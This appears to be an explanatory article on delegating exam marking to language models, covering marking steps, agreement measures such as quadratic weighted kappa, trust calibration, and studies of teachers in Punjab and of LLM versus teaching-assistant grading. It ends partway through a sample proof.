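# Delegating assessment to language models: where human judgement is needed and how trust is calibrated

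## The steps of marking, and what it means to trust a marker

Automated marking is the use of software to do some or all of the scoring of students' work. It is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Scanners were reading multiple-choice sheets decades ago, and software has long scored essays in two large tests for university applicants, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened the range of marking that schools and universities can try to automate. A teacher can give a model a question, a marking guide and an answer, and get back a score with a paragraph of comments, without anyone having built a marking program for that question.

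Delegation here means giving a model a defined step of assessment while a person or institution stays answerable for the result. How much a teacher can reasonably delegate depends partly on what the assessment is for. Formative assessment is meant to help a student improve, while summative assessment produces a mark or result that counts. A student who gets a poor comment on a draft can ask about it the next day, but one who gets a wrong mark in a school-leaving exam may lose a university place and never learn why.

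### Nine steps

Marking is a single phase in the University of Zurich's *AI-assisted Assessment Lifecycle*, part of a Swiss project on software for grading exams. It is the fourth of five phases, after the design of the assessment, the preparation of questions and the exam itself, and before the review in which students go over their performance. Marking can be divided further into nine steps, each with its own standard, meaning whatever a person checks an output against.

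| Step | What the work consists of | Standard to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Writing the question, the answer key or rubric, and sample solutions | The syllabus and a batch of real answers |
| Reading or transcribing | Turning handwriting into text | The original page |
| Matching answers to a key | Comparing a letter, number or word with the listed answer | The key |
| Applying a rubric | Deciding which listed points or level descriptions fit the answer | The rubric, with marked examples |
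| Judging overall quality | Weighing the piece as a whole | An experienced marker's sense of quality |
| Writing feedback | Telling the student what to change and how | The work, the rubric and knowledge of the student |
| Moderating | Comparing markers and correcting those who drift | Scripts that a senior examiner has marked |
| Deciding the result | Turning marks into a grade or a pass | Cut scores and the institution's rules |
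| Hearing appeals | Looking again at a disputed mark | The script, the rubric and the record of the first marking |

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. A cut score is the score that separates one result, such as a pass, from the next.

Copying out handwriting may not be the safest of these steps to hand over, although it appears to be. Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, points out that handwriting software built on language models makes different mistakes from older character recognition. It can substitute a common word for the exact one, "correct" an apparent error, or put text into a more familiar order. A pupil who writes *definately* may then get credit for a spelling they do not know, and nobody marking the typed version will notice. Most scripts in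 England's regulated exams are still handwritten. The University of Zurich's *Knowledge Base* concentrates on digital exams because of the same difficulty with answers that students write under stress, in poor handwriting and out of order on the page.

Setting criteria continues after the exam begins. After a mathematics pilot, the University of Zurich's *Qualitative Analysis* recommends returning to the rubric after about 100 answers, because students had written things that its first version did not cover. Political science graders in the same project preferred small yes-or-no criteria to larger ones with partial points. If a department gives a model a finished rubric on the first day and uses it to score the whole cohort, it loses the point at which human markers would have corrected the rubric.

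Exams also differ greatly in how much expertise is left for the marking itself. Someone has to use academic judgement to write a good multiple-choice question and its key, as Williamson observes, but any person or machine able to read the chosen option can then mark it. With an extended essay, much of the judgement happens while the examiner is reading, so letting a model do the marking delegates far more than it does with multiple choice.

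### What an examiner does with an answer

Williamson describes four marking strategies: matching, scanning, scrutinising and evaluating. They come from Suto and Greatorex's *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process* (2006), a study of twelve examiners for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England and Wales take at about sixteen. Six examiners marked a mathematics paper and six marked a business studies paper. They marked three batches of scripts in silence, then a fourth while saying aloud what they would normally have said to themselves.

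An invented exam question makes the strategies easier to tell apart. *A bond pays its owner a fixed £30 a year. Interest rates rise. Does the market price of the bond rise or fall, and why?* The question carries four marks, one each for saying that the price falls, that the payment stays the same, that newer bonds now pay more, and that buyers will therefore take the old bond only at a lower price.

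An examiner who glances at the first line for the word "falls" is matching. The examiner knows where to look, and only the shape of what the student wrote matters. Scanning means searching the whole answer for a detail, here some mention of the fixed payment. The examiner may only need to spot a visible pattern, such as "£30", but a student who writes "you don't get any extra" has made the same point, and the examiner has to understand the sentence to see it. Evaluating means deciding whether the explanation is true, relevant and complete, and it draws on subject knowledge, past marking and the advice of senior examiners. Scrutinising begins when an answer is wrong or unexpected. If a student writes that the price "rises" and then explains well why buyers will pay less, the examiner has to work out what the student was thinking and whether "rises" was a slip.

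One of the business studies examiners came across a real case of this when a candidate named a company's finance director as a decision-maker, an unusual answer that a simple answer key would not have included. The examiner checked who the person was, reasoned that a finance director can sometimes influence key decisions, and gave two marks.

Suto and Greatorex studied a small group of examiners marking only two exam papers, and four of the examiners did not finish their scripts. Thinking aloud may also change how examiners think. But other senior examiners recognised the strategies, and Williamson notes that separate studies have produced similar descriptions. For anyone planning to delegate marking, Suto and Greatorex's most useful finding is that the strategy depends on the answer as well as the question. A strong response that follows the mark scheme may need only matching, while a weak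 or peculiar response to the same question needs evaluation or scrutiny. If software marks the "mechanical" questions and people mark the "evaluative" ones, the software will therefore still get some hard cases, and these will tend to be the answers of students who think or write in unexpected ways.

### Holding a standard

In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), the Australian education researcher Royce Sadler gave an account of judgement that covers the evaluative end of this range. To judge a piece of work, a teacher must have a concept of the quality appropriate to the task and be able to compare the work with it. Some criteria are sharp, with an abrupt change from one state to another, such as from correct to incorrect, and in principle one can always say which side an answer is on. The answer "falls" in the bond question is judged by a sharp criterion.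 Other criteria are fuzzy. Originality in an essay varies continuously from none to a great deal, and the word means little outside the context in which a teacher uses it.

Sadler defines a qualitative judgement as one that a person makes directly and that a non-expert could not reproduce with a formula. Williamson similarly argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, because such judgement involves deliberating about someone else's thinking. A system that does not judge in this sense might still give the marks a good judge would have given, and whether it does has to be tested rather than settled by definition.

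The more practical difficulty in Sadler's account is that experienced teachers recognise excellent work when they see it, yet often struggle to say in advance what they are looking for. Sadler collected at least 50 published criteria for judging written composition, from accuracy to voice, while the usual lists have seven to ten. Markers use the rest only when a particular essay makes them relevant. Part of a marker's skill is knowing when a listed criterion does not apply, or when an unlisted one should. A rubric therefore gives a model only the part of the standard that somebody managed to put into words. Sadler's remedy for students was to combine written descriptions with several examples of work at each level, which seems sensible for models too. Even with a rubric, law graders in the Zurich pilots frequently needed to look at example solutions.

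Sadler argues that improvement requires a standard, a comparison of the work with that standard, and action by the student that narrows the gap between them. Sadler calls information that never leads to such action "dangling data", and a bare grade can be an example. A model might therefore assign the right mark but give useless feedback, or give a comment that helps a student revise a paragraph even though the attached score is off by one.

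### One question at three levels of automation

The University of Zurich's *Grading Framework* distinguishes assisted, semiautomated and automated grading. Suppose a student answers the bond question, "It falls. You still only get £30, and nobody wants that when other bonds pay better." This clearly earns the first three marks. The fourth is arguable, because the student only implies that buyers will want a lower price.

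In assisted grading, software makes the grader's work easier but does not influence the points. The software might draft the four criteria for the lecturer to correct and approve. It might also highlight the words "still only get £30" as relevant to the fixed payment, without indicating whether they earn the mark. The grader reads the answer and decides all four marks, including the doubtful one.

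In semiautomated grading, the software proposes a score, say three out of four, and the grader can accept or change it. The grader still makes the decision but now starts from a suggestion, which creates a risk of anchoring, where the suggested score pulls the grader's judgement towards it.

In automated grading, the software awards three marks and goes on to the next script. People check a sample of the results and adjust the grading curve, so a person considers the student's fourth mark only if this script is in the sample. The Zurich framework recommends this approach when the criteria are clear and objective, but the criteria for the last mark of the bond question are not.

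The system described in the University of Zurich's *Grading Platform* stays at the assisted level, for reasons drawn from a survey in which lecturers rated workload as their biggest problem with open questions (3.95 out of 5), followed by inconsistency between graders (3.50). A language model scores every answer on every criterion, but the system still counts as assisted because graders never see those scores. The software uses them to place similar answers next to each other and, after grading, to flag human marks that look out of line. The order of the answers may also affect marks a little. Sadler mentions that markers become more severe or more lenient depending on what they have just read, and graders interviewed by the Zurich team spoke of contrast effects. A run of near-identical answers should make marks more consistent within the run, though it might also change how graders see the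 first different answer.

The boundary between semiautomated and automated grading is not sharp. Williamson reports an argument from legal research that if a person implements a system's output without challenging it, the system has in effect made the decision. A tired grader who accepts 200 suggestions in a row without challenging them has therefore moved to automated grading, even though nobody chose it. *AI-assisted grading*, the University of Zurich's overview of its project, concludes that AI is not yet accurate enough for full automation.

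Any of the three levels can use either a fine-tuned model or a prompted general-purpose model. To fine-tune a model, an exam board takes one that a developer has already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on answers to a particular question and the marks examiners gave them. The fine-tuned model then predicts the mark those examiners would have given a new answer. It learns the examiners' expert judgement from the training marks, along with any bias in them. A prompted general-purpose model has no such training. The user supplies the mark scheme, the answer and perhaps a few marked examples, and the model generates a mark. A new question needs only a new prompt. This flexibility is especially attractive in England, where exam boards almost never try questions out beforehand or reuse them, and so seldom have marked answers to train on. However, Williamson notes that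 the same prompt and answer can lead to different marks on different occasions, even at the settings that should minimise variation, and that a provider may update a model without announcing it. In the essay-scoring research that Williamson reviews, which runs to 2025, models trained for a single task still tended to do better than general ones.

### Measuring agreement

Most evidence about a scoring model takes the form of a comparison with human marks. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of scripts on which two markers give the same score. Its weakness is that a one-mark slip and a four-mark blunder count the same. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also measures agreement between two markers, but it corrects for chance and gives large differences more weight than small ones. For a scale with *k* possible scores,

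**QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)**, where **wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²**

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts that the first marker scored *i* and the second scored *j*. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the number of scripts the first marker scored *i* times the number the second scored *j*, divided by the total number of scripts. Both sums run over every pair of scores. Because the weight grows with the square of the gap, a three-mark difference counts nine times as much as a one-mark difference. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

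Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 6, with a senior examiner's marks as the reference.

| Script | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Marker A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Marker B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Marker C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

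Markers A and B each match the reference on six of ten scripts, so both have 60% exact agreement, and they make errors on the same four. Marker A is off by one mark each time, so its squared differences add up to 4. Assigning A's ten marks to the scripts at random would give an expected total of 32, so its QWK is 1 − 4/32, or 0.875. (The divisor (k − 1)² appears in both totals and cancels.) Marker B is off by three marks each time, which gives a total of 36 against an expected 40 by chance, and a QWK of 1 − 36/40, or 0.10. Marker B also awards two of each mark from 1 to 5, just as the reference does, so an administrator who looked only at the average and spread of marks would not notice its errors.

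Marker C adds one mark to every script. Exact agreement is zero, but the squared differences total only 10 against a chance total of 50, so QWK is 0.80. A marker can therefore be consistently lenient and still have a high QWK. The Zurich team found that AI marks were often more lenient than those of human graders. Researchers at the University of Passau found that GPT, OpenAI's family of models, tended to be more generous than people when it scored text answers by points, in some cases by almost a full grade. One extra mark on every script would pass candidates who should have fallen just short of the cut score.

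QWK also depends on how widely the marks spread. Suppose the reference had given five essays a 3 and five a 4, and a marker gave two essays in each group the other score. Exact agreement would again be 60%, with no error larger than one mark, as with Marker A. But the chance total would fall to 5, and QWK would be 1 − 4/5, or 0.20. QWK figures from exams with different spreads are therefore not directly comparable. A QWK reported without the exact agreement and the average difference also leaves out a good deal.

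The natural benchmark for a model's agreement with a human marker is the agreement between two human markers who score the same scripts without seeing each other's marks. Accuracy is a suitable measure for multiple-choice items, which have a correct mark, but an essay may have a range of legitimate marks. Although exam boards often treat the principal examiner's mark as definitive, as Williamson says, that does not make it objectively correct, and "agreement" is the better word. If two trained examiners match on 60% of essays, a model that matches one of them on 60% has done about as well as a colleague would. A 90% requirement would force the model to copy one examiner's habits. The agreement between human markers also describes the service students get now, which a model would supplement or replace.

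Agreement between markers does not prove that they are correct. Sadler pointed out that two people who judge the same essay without conferring are still using the same method. If both are impressed by length, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. An independent check would have to use a different method, but often the only way to check a judgement of an essay's quality is to make another qualitative judgement. Sadler's example of a different method was a computer program that counted commas, prepositions and uncommon words. A fine-tuned scoring model is not independent in this way, because its developers trained it to reproduce human marks. It may even reproduce them using a feature, such as length, that predicts examiners' marks but is not part of what they mean to reward. The University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* calls its human grades a "ground truth", which is a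 standard technical term for a reference set and should be read only in that sense.

Two markers with the same agreement figures can also differ in the pattern of their errors. A large exam has many human markers, whose mistakes partly vary from one marker to another. A single model that undervalues a turn of phrase could do so in every script that contains it. According to a 2023 analysis by Newton, which Williamson draws on, the public forgives random unreliability more readily than bias, because a qualification is supposed to reward competence impartially. A model could therefore match examiners' average agreement and still be a less acceptable marker.

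### Trust, warrant and confidence

Engineers studied a similar problem in cockpits and factories long before teachers had chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. A teacher with 120 scripts due on Monday may rely on a model she does not much trust, while another may trust a model but not use it because the school forbids it.

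Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. In marking, the consequences come from what people do, so calibrated trust amounts to relying on the system as much as its reliability on the task warrants.

Trust can also be too coarse, which is why "on the task at hand" matters. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. With low functional specificity, a person trusts or distrusts a whole system without regard to its separate functions. For example, a teacher might let a model grade essays because it has marked vocabulary tests correctly all term. With low temporal specificity, trust does not adjust to changes from one moment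 or situation to the next, such as an unannounced update to the model or a new question that students answer in unfamiliar ways.

Warrant is the evidence and safeguards that justify a given level of trust. A teacher may, by luck, place the right amount of trust in a model without any warrant, and an exam board may have strong evidence for a system that its markers refuse to use. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base trust: how the automation has performed, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. The process inside a language model is largely closed to inspection, even by its developers, so trust has to rest mostly on performance. But performance on one question is limited evidence of performance on the next. Williamson cites studies in which changing a surface detail, such as swapping a word for a synonym, altered the results.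 For high-stakes exams, agreement figures are only one part of a validity argument, which is a reasoned case that marks measure what they should and are suitable for the way they are used.

A small check also justifies much less trust than a large one, though a teacher may feel just as confident after either. Suppose she compares ten of a model's marks with her own and finds no errors. A model that gets one script in ten wrong would pass that check about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten), and one that gets a quarter of scripts wrong would pass about 6% of the time. If she checked 100 scripts, a model with a 10% error rate would almost never pass.

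Confidence is a property of the model's output. A model has calibrated confidence if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The probability that a language model assigns to its next word measures how likely that word is to follow in the text, not how likely the mark is to be right. Software can also display a percentage that the model generates to rate its own answer, which may be no more dependable. A figure of 95% beside a mark becomes part of the warrant only after someone has compared many such figures with examiners' marks on the same kind of question.

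## How teachers in Punjab decided what to hand over

Few teachers have comparisons like that to guide them. Many use a general-purpose chatbot on their own phone and decide for themselves which parts of their work to give it. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) studied how 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, made that decision. The team, from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, also interviewed four administrators and one student between March and October 2026. Six of the teachers worked in government schools, five in private schools, one in a school run by a non-governmental organisation and one in a vocational institute. Their classes ranged from about 6 pupils to 70.

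The interviewers asked teachers about eleven tasks, from making a vocabulary list to writing to a parent about a child's behaviour. For each task, they asked whether the teacher would use AI, how it would help, how much checking it would need and whom an error would affect. One researcher then sorted the answers into twelve categories of work and gave each teacher a code from A to D in every category. A meant the teacher kept AI out of the task. B meant AI could only suggest ideas or check something. C meant AI could write a draft for the teacher to revise or approve, and D meant it could do a large part of the work or produce something close to the final version.

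| Category of work | A | B | C | D | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Presentations and content | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Worksheets for different levels | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Quiz grading | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy and training | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Report-card comments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
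| Data analysis and monitoring | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Messages to parents | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One teacher took different positions on different messages to parents, so that row adds up to 12.

These codes record what teachers said they did or would do, and nobody observed them doing it. One researcher assigned all the codes, so we can't tell how often another reader would have chosen a C instead of a B. The sample is also too small to estimate what share of Punjab's teachers would accept AI marking, with only thirteen teachers, some of them found through referrals. The unclear codes fall mostly on government-school teachers. Four of the six have no clear position on feedback, but only one has no clear position on quiz grading, so the sectors are easier to compare on quiz grading.

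### Activities but not objectives

Nine of the 13 teachers accepted AI drafts, or greater AI involvement, for lesson planning. One science teacher dictated lesson plans to ChatGPT in voice messages while commuting between schools. But no teacher accepted an AI draft of the learning objectives, the part of a plan that states what pupils should learn. Eight of the nine who delegated planning either kept AI out of the objectives or limited it to formatting and suggestions, and the ninth's position was unclear. The NGO teacher said AI could propose activities and draft the sequence of a plan, but she decided what the pupils were supposed to learn.

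Farooq and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call standard-anchored delegation. A teacher hands over part of the work when a standard outside the model defines a correct output and the teacher can both state that standard and apply it to what the model produces. The idea extends Sadler's account of judging students' work to the output of a model.

One computer science teacher at a government school asked AI for a twelve-question exam paper and compared it with the prescribed textbook. Only three or four of the questions matched. He kept using AI to draft papers, but checked them against the book. Another teacher might supply the standard at the start by including a rubric in the request. Either way, someone has to know the standard well enough to notice when the output departs from it.

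How to encourage a discouraged pupil depends on circumstances that no rubric lists, and 11 of the 13 teachers excluded AI from this task. The science teacher who dictated lesson plans worked around the problem by describing the student's circumstances in the request, and then accepted AI's draft wording. Marks can also leave out a student's circumstances. A biology teacher had AI analyse results question by question and colour them red, amber and green, but he would not let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital.

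Even a written standard is of little use to a teacher who has not mastered it. The same science teacher twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, and the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the main textbook. After that, the teacher made it a rule to read the textbook first and use AI once the topic was clear. A physics teacher warned of incorrect content with a polished structure, which a colleague without a grounding in the subject would pass on to the class.

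The explanation fits lesson plans and exam papers well, but it is less convincing for encouragement and objectives, the two tasks that teachers guarded most. The eleven who excluded AI from encouragement may have felt that care has to come from a person, and Farooq and colleagues concede that this explains their choice better. Objectives do have a standard, because a teacher could check a drafted set against the curriculum. Farooq and colleagues reply that objectives are the standard for the rest of the plan, and that teachers wanted to choose that standard themselves. That is plausible, but the interviewers had asked about using AI to *format* objectives. This gave teachers little reason to talk about having AI write them, so some of the B codes may reflect the wording of the question.

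The authors also conclude that teachers in their sample delegated only when a standard was available. This is hard to test because they define a standard broadly enough to include a teacher's private knowledge of a student once the teacher has typed it into a prompt. Almost any draft that a teacher accepts will have been judged against some standard of that kind. The converse is easier to test. If checking is all that matters, a teacher who has a standard, can state it and can apply it should be willing to delegate.

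### Answer keys that teachers left unused

Quiz grading should be an easy case for this prediction, since a quiz usually comes with an answer key. Six of the 13 teachers accepted AI drafts or a larger role for AI in this task. They were four of the five private-school teachers, the teacher at the vocational institute, and one of the six government-school teachers. Those who explained their conditions wanted the model to have the grading standard first. A computer science teacher at a private school accepted AI marking of multiple-choice questions, but accepted it for other work only if the request included the full rubric. The teacher would keep this condition even when short of time.

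Three government-school teachers refused AI marking altogether, even though their quizzes had answer keys. One, a mathematics teacher with 24 years' experience, considered checking the teacher's own work and expected students to see AI-assisted checking as a shortcut. A social studies teacher thought quiz checking was one of the tasks that still had to involve the teacher's effort. The third, the computer science teacher who carefully cross-checked his exam papers, kept grading for himself, but the study records little about why. A fourth government-school teacher, who allowed AI only a limited role in grading, expected students to think that a teacher who admitted using it did not work hard.

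Farooq and colleagues treat these refusals as evidence that being able to check the work is not enough, and connect them with psychological research in which people judged work by the effort they believed had gone into it. A pupil learns from a marked quiz which answers were wrong, and also that the teacher sat down and read them. An answer key lets the teacher verify the marks, but it cannot show the pupil that the teacher read the answers.

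The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it rests on what three or four people said, and one of them doesn't fit it well. The social studies teacher who refused AI marking did accept AI drafts of report-card comments, which depend on knowing the particular child and which parents presumably read carefully. Neither the lack of a standard nor the wish to show effort would explain that. The one government-school teacher who welcomed AI marking fits much better, having accepted near-final help with quizzes but none with report cards. There may also have been a practical obstacle to AI marking. If the quizzes were on paper, a teacher with a class of 70 would have had to photograph or type up 70 sets of answers before a chatbot could mark them.

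It is also uncertain whether the teachers were right about their students, since the Punjab team interviewed only one student and research elsewhere is mixed. In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), students who had received AI assessments of their class projects rated the AI's grading as fair. But 60% thought the feedback from human teaching assistants was fairer, although the AI had given them higher grades, and 55% trusted the assistants' feedback more. Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) were happy with an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to validate marks that counted. Staff on their course already did this in exams, which may have shaped the preference. If pupils in Punjab feel the same way, teachers may have less to fear from automating a short practice quiz than a test that counts. The government-school teacher who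 accepted AI marking took a similar view, considering it less sensitive to tell students about AI use on a quiz than in personal feedback.

Even when a teacher marks by hand, students who already suspect their teachers of using AI heavily may not believe it. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, surveyed 236 teachers and students at German universities about AI use in six academic tasks, such as writing and translating, and paid them for accurate guesses about the other group's use. Each group's guesses about how much of a task the other gave to AI were off by about 26 points on a 100-point scale, and were generally too high. Marking was not one of the six tasks, and the figures for actual use were all self-reported.

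### Who had time to check

Government-school teachers had the most to gain from faster marking because they had the largest classes, but they also had the least help checking a model's output. The mathematics teacher taught classes of 50 to 70 and described having to make up a month of lessons missed because of other duties, including polio campaigns, elections and exam invigilation. This teacher expected colleagues with such a backlog to stop asking whether the effects of AI were good or bad. The private-school teacher who insisted on a full rubric had classes of 6 to 12 and planning software that the school supplied.

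The interviews also show a divide in institutional support, which the researchers rated as a strong theme for four of the five private-school teachers and none of the six in government schools. The biology teacher at a private school received a monthly staff award for using AI in lesson planning and went on to lead regional training. One government-school teacher learned from peers, and another used Google's Gemini regularly though few colleagues did. The split over quiz grading may therefore have several causes. Government-school teachers expected students to look for signs of effort, but they also had less training and less time, and a study of 13 people cannot separate these influences.

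Administrators had made very different arrangements. The NGO teacher, who also coordinated other staff, reviewed her colleagues' AI-assisted work, so each teacher had less to check. At one college, a vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook, but teachers kept using it informally. The head of a vocational institute said there was no policy and everyone used AI for their own ease. He allowed AI grading if the teacher checked that the marking was correct, but this condition does little unless teachers have time to check.

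At the time of the interviews, the province's School Education Department had issued no guidelines on teachers' use of generative AI. AI has since become a bigger subject in Punjab. Workshops for 25,898 "focal persons" (designated contacts) began across the province on 23 November 2026, *AI schooling hinges on teacher training* (Lodhi, 2026) reports. In 2027, examiners for the exam boards are due to mark about 11 million scanned answer sheets on screen, using a system with built-in AI, according to *Punjab to Mark 11 Million Exam Papers With AI in 2027* (Faisal, 2026). The chairman of the province's task force on exam reform expects AI to reduce human error and address students' long-standing complaints about marking. He evidently hopes that students will find marking with AI more credible, whereas the teachers who refused to use it for marking expected students to think less of them if they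 did.

### What disclosure told students

The interviewers used two scenarios to ask teachers about telling students that AI had been used. In one, a teacher uses AI to draft feedback on a weak essay and then edits it. In the other, a teacher uses AI to help mark a short quiz and checks the result. The teachers disagreed, mainly because they had different expectations of what students would infer. The science teacher would always tell students, since they could recognise AI-generated text anyway. The private-school teacher who insisted on rubrics feared that students would dismiss AI-drafted feedback as the work of a machine, but supported disclosing AI marking against a rubric, because a teacher could explain the method.

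The one student in the study had a slightly different concern and wanted feedback to reflect the teacher's own judgement. They accepted AI wording if it carried the teacher's reading of the work and the assessment criteria, but not feedback that the teacher had pasted in without reading. If this student had discovered that a teacher had concealed the use of AI, they would have gone to someone else for help.

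Farooq and colleagues therefore propose that teachers disclose what they reviewed instead of just attaching an AI label. Software could log a teacher's edits and draft a statement for her to confirm, for example that she had marked the work against the chapter 6 rubric and rewritten the comments on two questions. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a secondary-school project, offers some support for this. Students in the project questioned AI scores, especially when friendly comments came with a low grade, and teachers restored trust by explaining the feedback.

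Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke's experiments at the University of Arizona are less encouraging. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), written for the university, summarises the 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Trust still declined with gentler disclosures, including one that a human had reviewed the AI's output. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. A statement about particular questions and a named rubric might work better than a general assurance of human review, but nobody has shown that it does. These results give some support to teachers who expect to lose trust by disclosing AI use, although they risk losing more if they keep quiet and are found out.

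### How much trust explains

Earlier research gave trust a larger role in such decisions. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed four factors that affect whether people want to delegate a task to AI: their motivation to do it, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the machine. They tested the idea on 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to walking the dog, using 992 usable responses from Americans on an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person rated one task and chose one of four arrangements, ranging from no AI assistance to full automation. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks.

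Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking an expert. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Neither risk nor motivation correlated significantly with willingness to delegate once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

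Lubars and Tan's 100 tasks did not include marking, and their survey asked about whole tasks, whereas the Punjab teachers divided theirs. A single rating for lesson planning would have missed the difference between activities and objectives. Trust is also a poor explanation for why the government-school teacher drafted exam papers with AI. He could hardly have expected the model to do this reliably when eight or nine questions out of twelve did not match the textbook. He delegated the drafting because he could find the bad questions, and checking them was evidently worth his time.

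The four factors also leave out what other people will think of someone who delegates. This may matter for one of the survey's tasks, reading bedtime stories to one's child. Respondents were reluctant to let AI do this, giving it an average of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), although they saw little risk in it. Lubars and Tan attribute this to parents' high motivation, but a child may also care who is reading, much as a pupil may care who marked the quiz. With about five responses per task, the average is only suggestive.

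An American study of university instructors suggests that trust and distrust of generative AI are separate attitudes that one person can hold at the same time. In *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 178 instructors at one university in March 2024. The instructors rated six statements that measured trust and six that measured distrust. The two sets of ratings were negatively correlated but formed separate factors, and some instructors scored high on both. One of these instructors had ChatGPT summarise census data for a class and checked a sample of the results, which Lyu and colleagues call "trust, but verify".

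An instructor can sensibly score high on both the trust and distrust scales. One of the trust statements was that AI can make instructors more efficient, and one of the distrust statements expressed concern about the accuracy of its output. The Punjab teacher with his textbook would probably agree with both. However, few of the American instructors had much experience with AI. Depending on the task, between 64% and 76% had never used AI for it, and the survey is now more than two years old.

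Lyu and colleagues also describe "blind distrust", in which instructors reject AI without direct experience or an explicit reason. Their main example is an instructor who wrote that AI did not belong at the university and gave no grounds in that answer. But the study's appendix quotes the same instructor complaining elsewhere in the questionnaire that students rely on AI too heavily and do not evaluate their sources. The mathematics teacher in Punjab might also have seemed blindly distrustful if the only evidence had been a ticked box refusing AI marking. Only an interview revealed that the objection was about how students would see the teacher.

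## Handing over feedback but keeping the grade

The interviewers in Punjab treated marking a quiz and commenting on students' work as separate tasks. A chatbot given an answer and a rubric will usually do both in one reply, and the teacher has to decide whether to keep both. In *When LLMs Help*, Princeton University researchers Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the two tasks separately. They compared a model with teaching assistants (TAs), the graduate and undergraduate students who grade much of the work in large American courses. The assignments asked for proofs and came from a course on economics and computing.

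The team chose the hardest proof question from a mid-semester assignment and drew 30 submissions at random. The question had five linked parts. A graduate TA, an undergraduate TA and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, each graded and commented on every submission. Two copies of o3-mini worked independently, and a third chose the better grade and the better comment. For each part, graders picked one level description for the quality of the solution and one for the quality of the writing. The table shows how often each pair of graders picked the same level.

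| | Graduate TA and undergraduate TA | Graduate TA and model | Undergraduate TA and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, part A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Solution, part B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| Solution, part C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Solution, part D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Solution, part E | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| Solution, all parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| Writing, all parts | 95% | 82% | 79% |

The TAs often disagreed with each other on parts C and D, so the model's differences from the graduate TAs there are unremarkable. On part E, however, the human graders agreed on 28 of the 30 submissions, while the model matched either of them on only ten.

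When two TAs disagreed, one of them had often missed a mistake. The model usually found the mistake, but it was poor at judging how much mistakes mattered and chose a lower level than the TAs did.

### One proof, read two ways

A sample question from the course shows how this can happen. A collector buys sealed packs, each containing one card picked at random from *n* different cards, and stops when the set is complete. Students must prove that the expected number of packs is Θ(*n* log *n*), meaning that for large *n* it stays between two fixed multiples of *n* log *n*. An invented student writes:

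*With k different cards in hand, the next pack holds a new one with probability (n − k)/n, so the wait is n/(n − k) packs. Adding the waits from k = 0 to k = n − 1 gives n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is Θ(n log n).*

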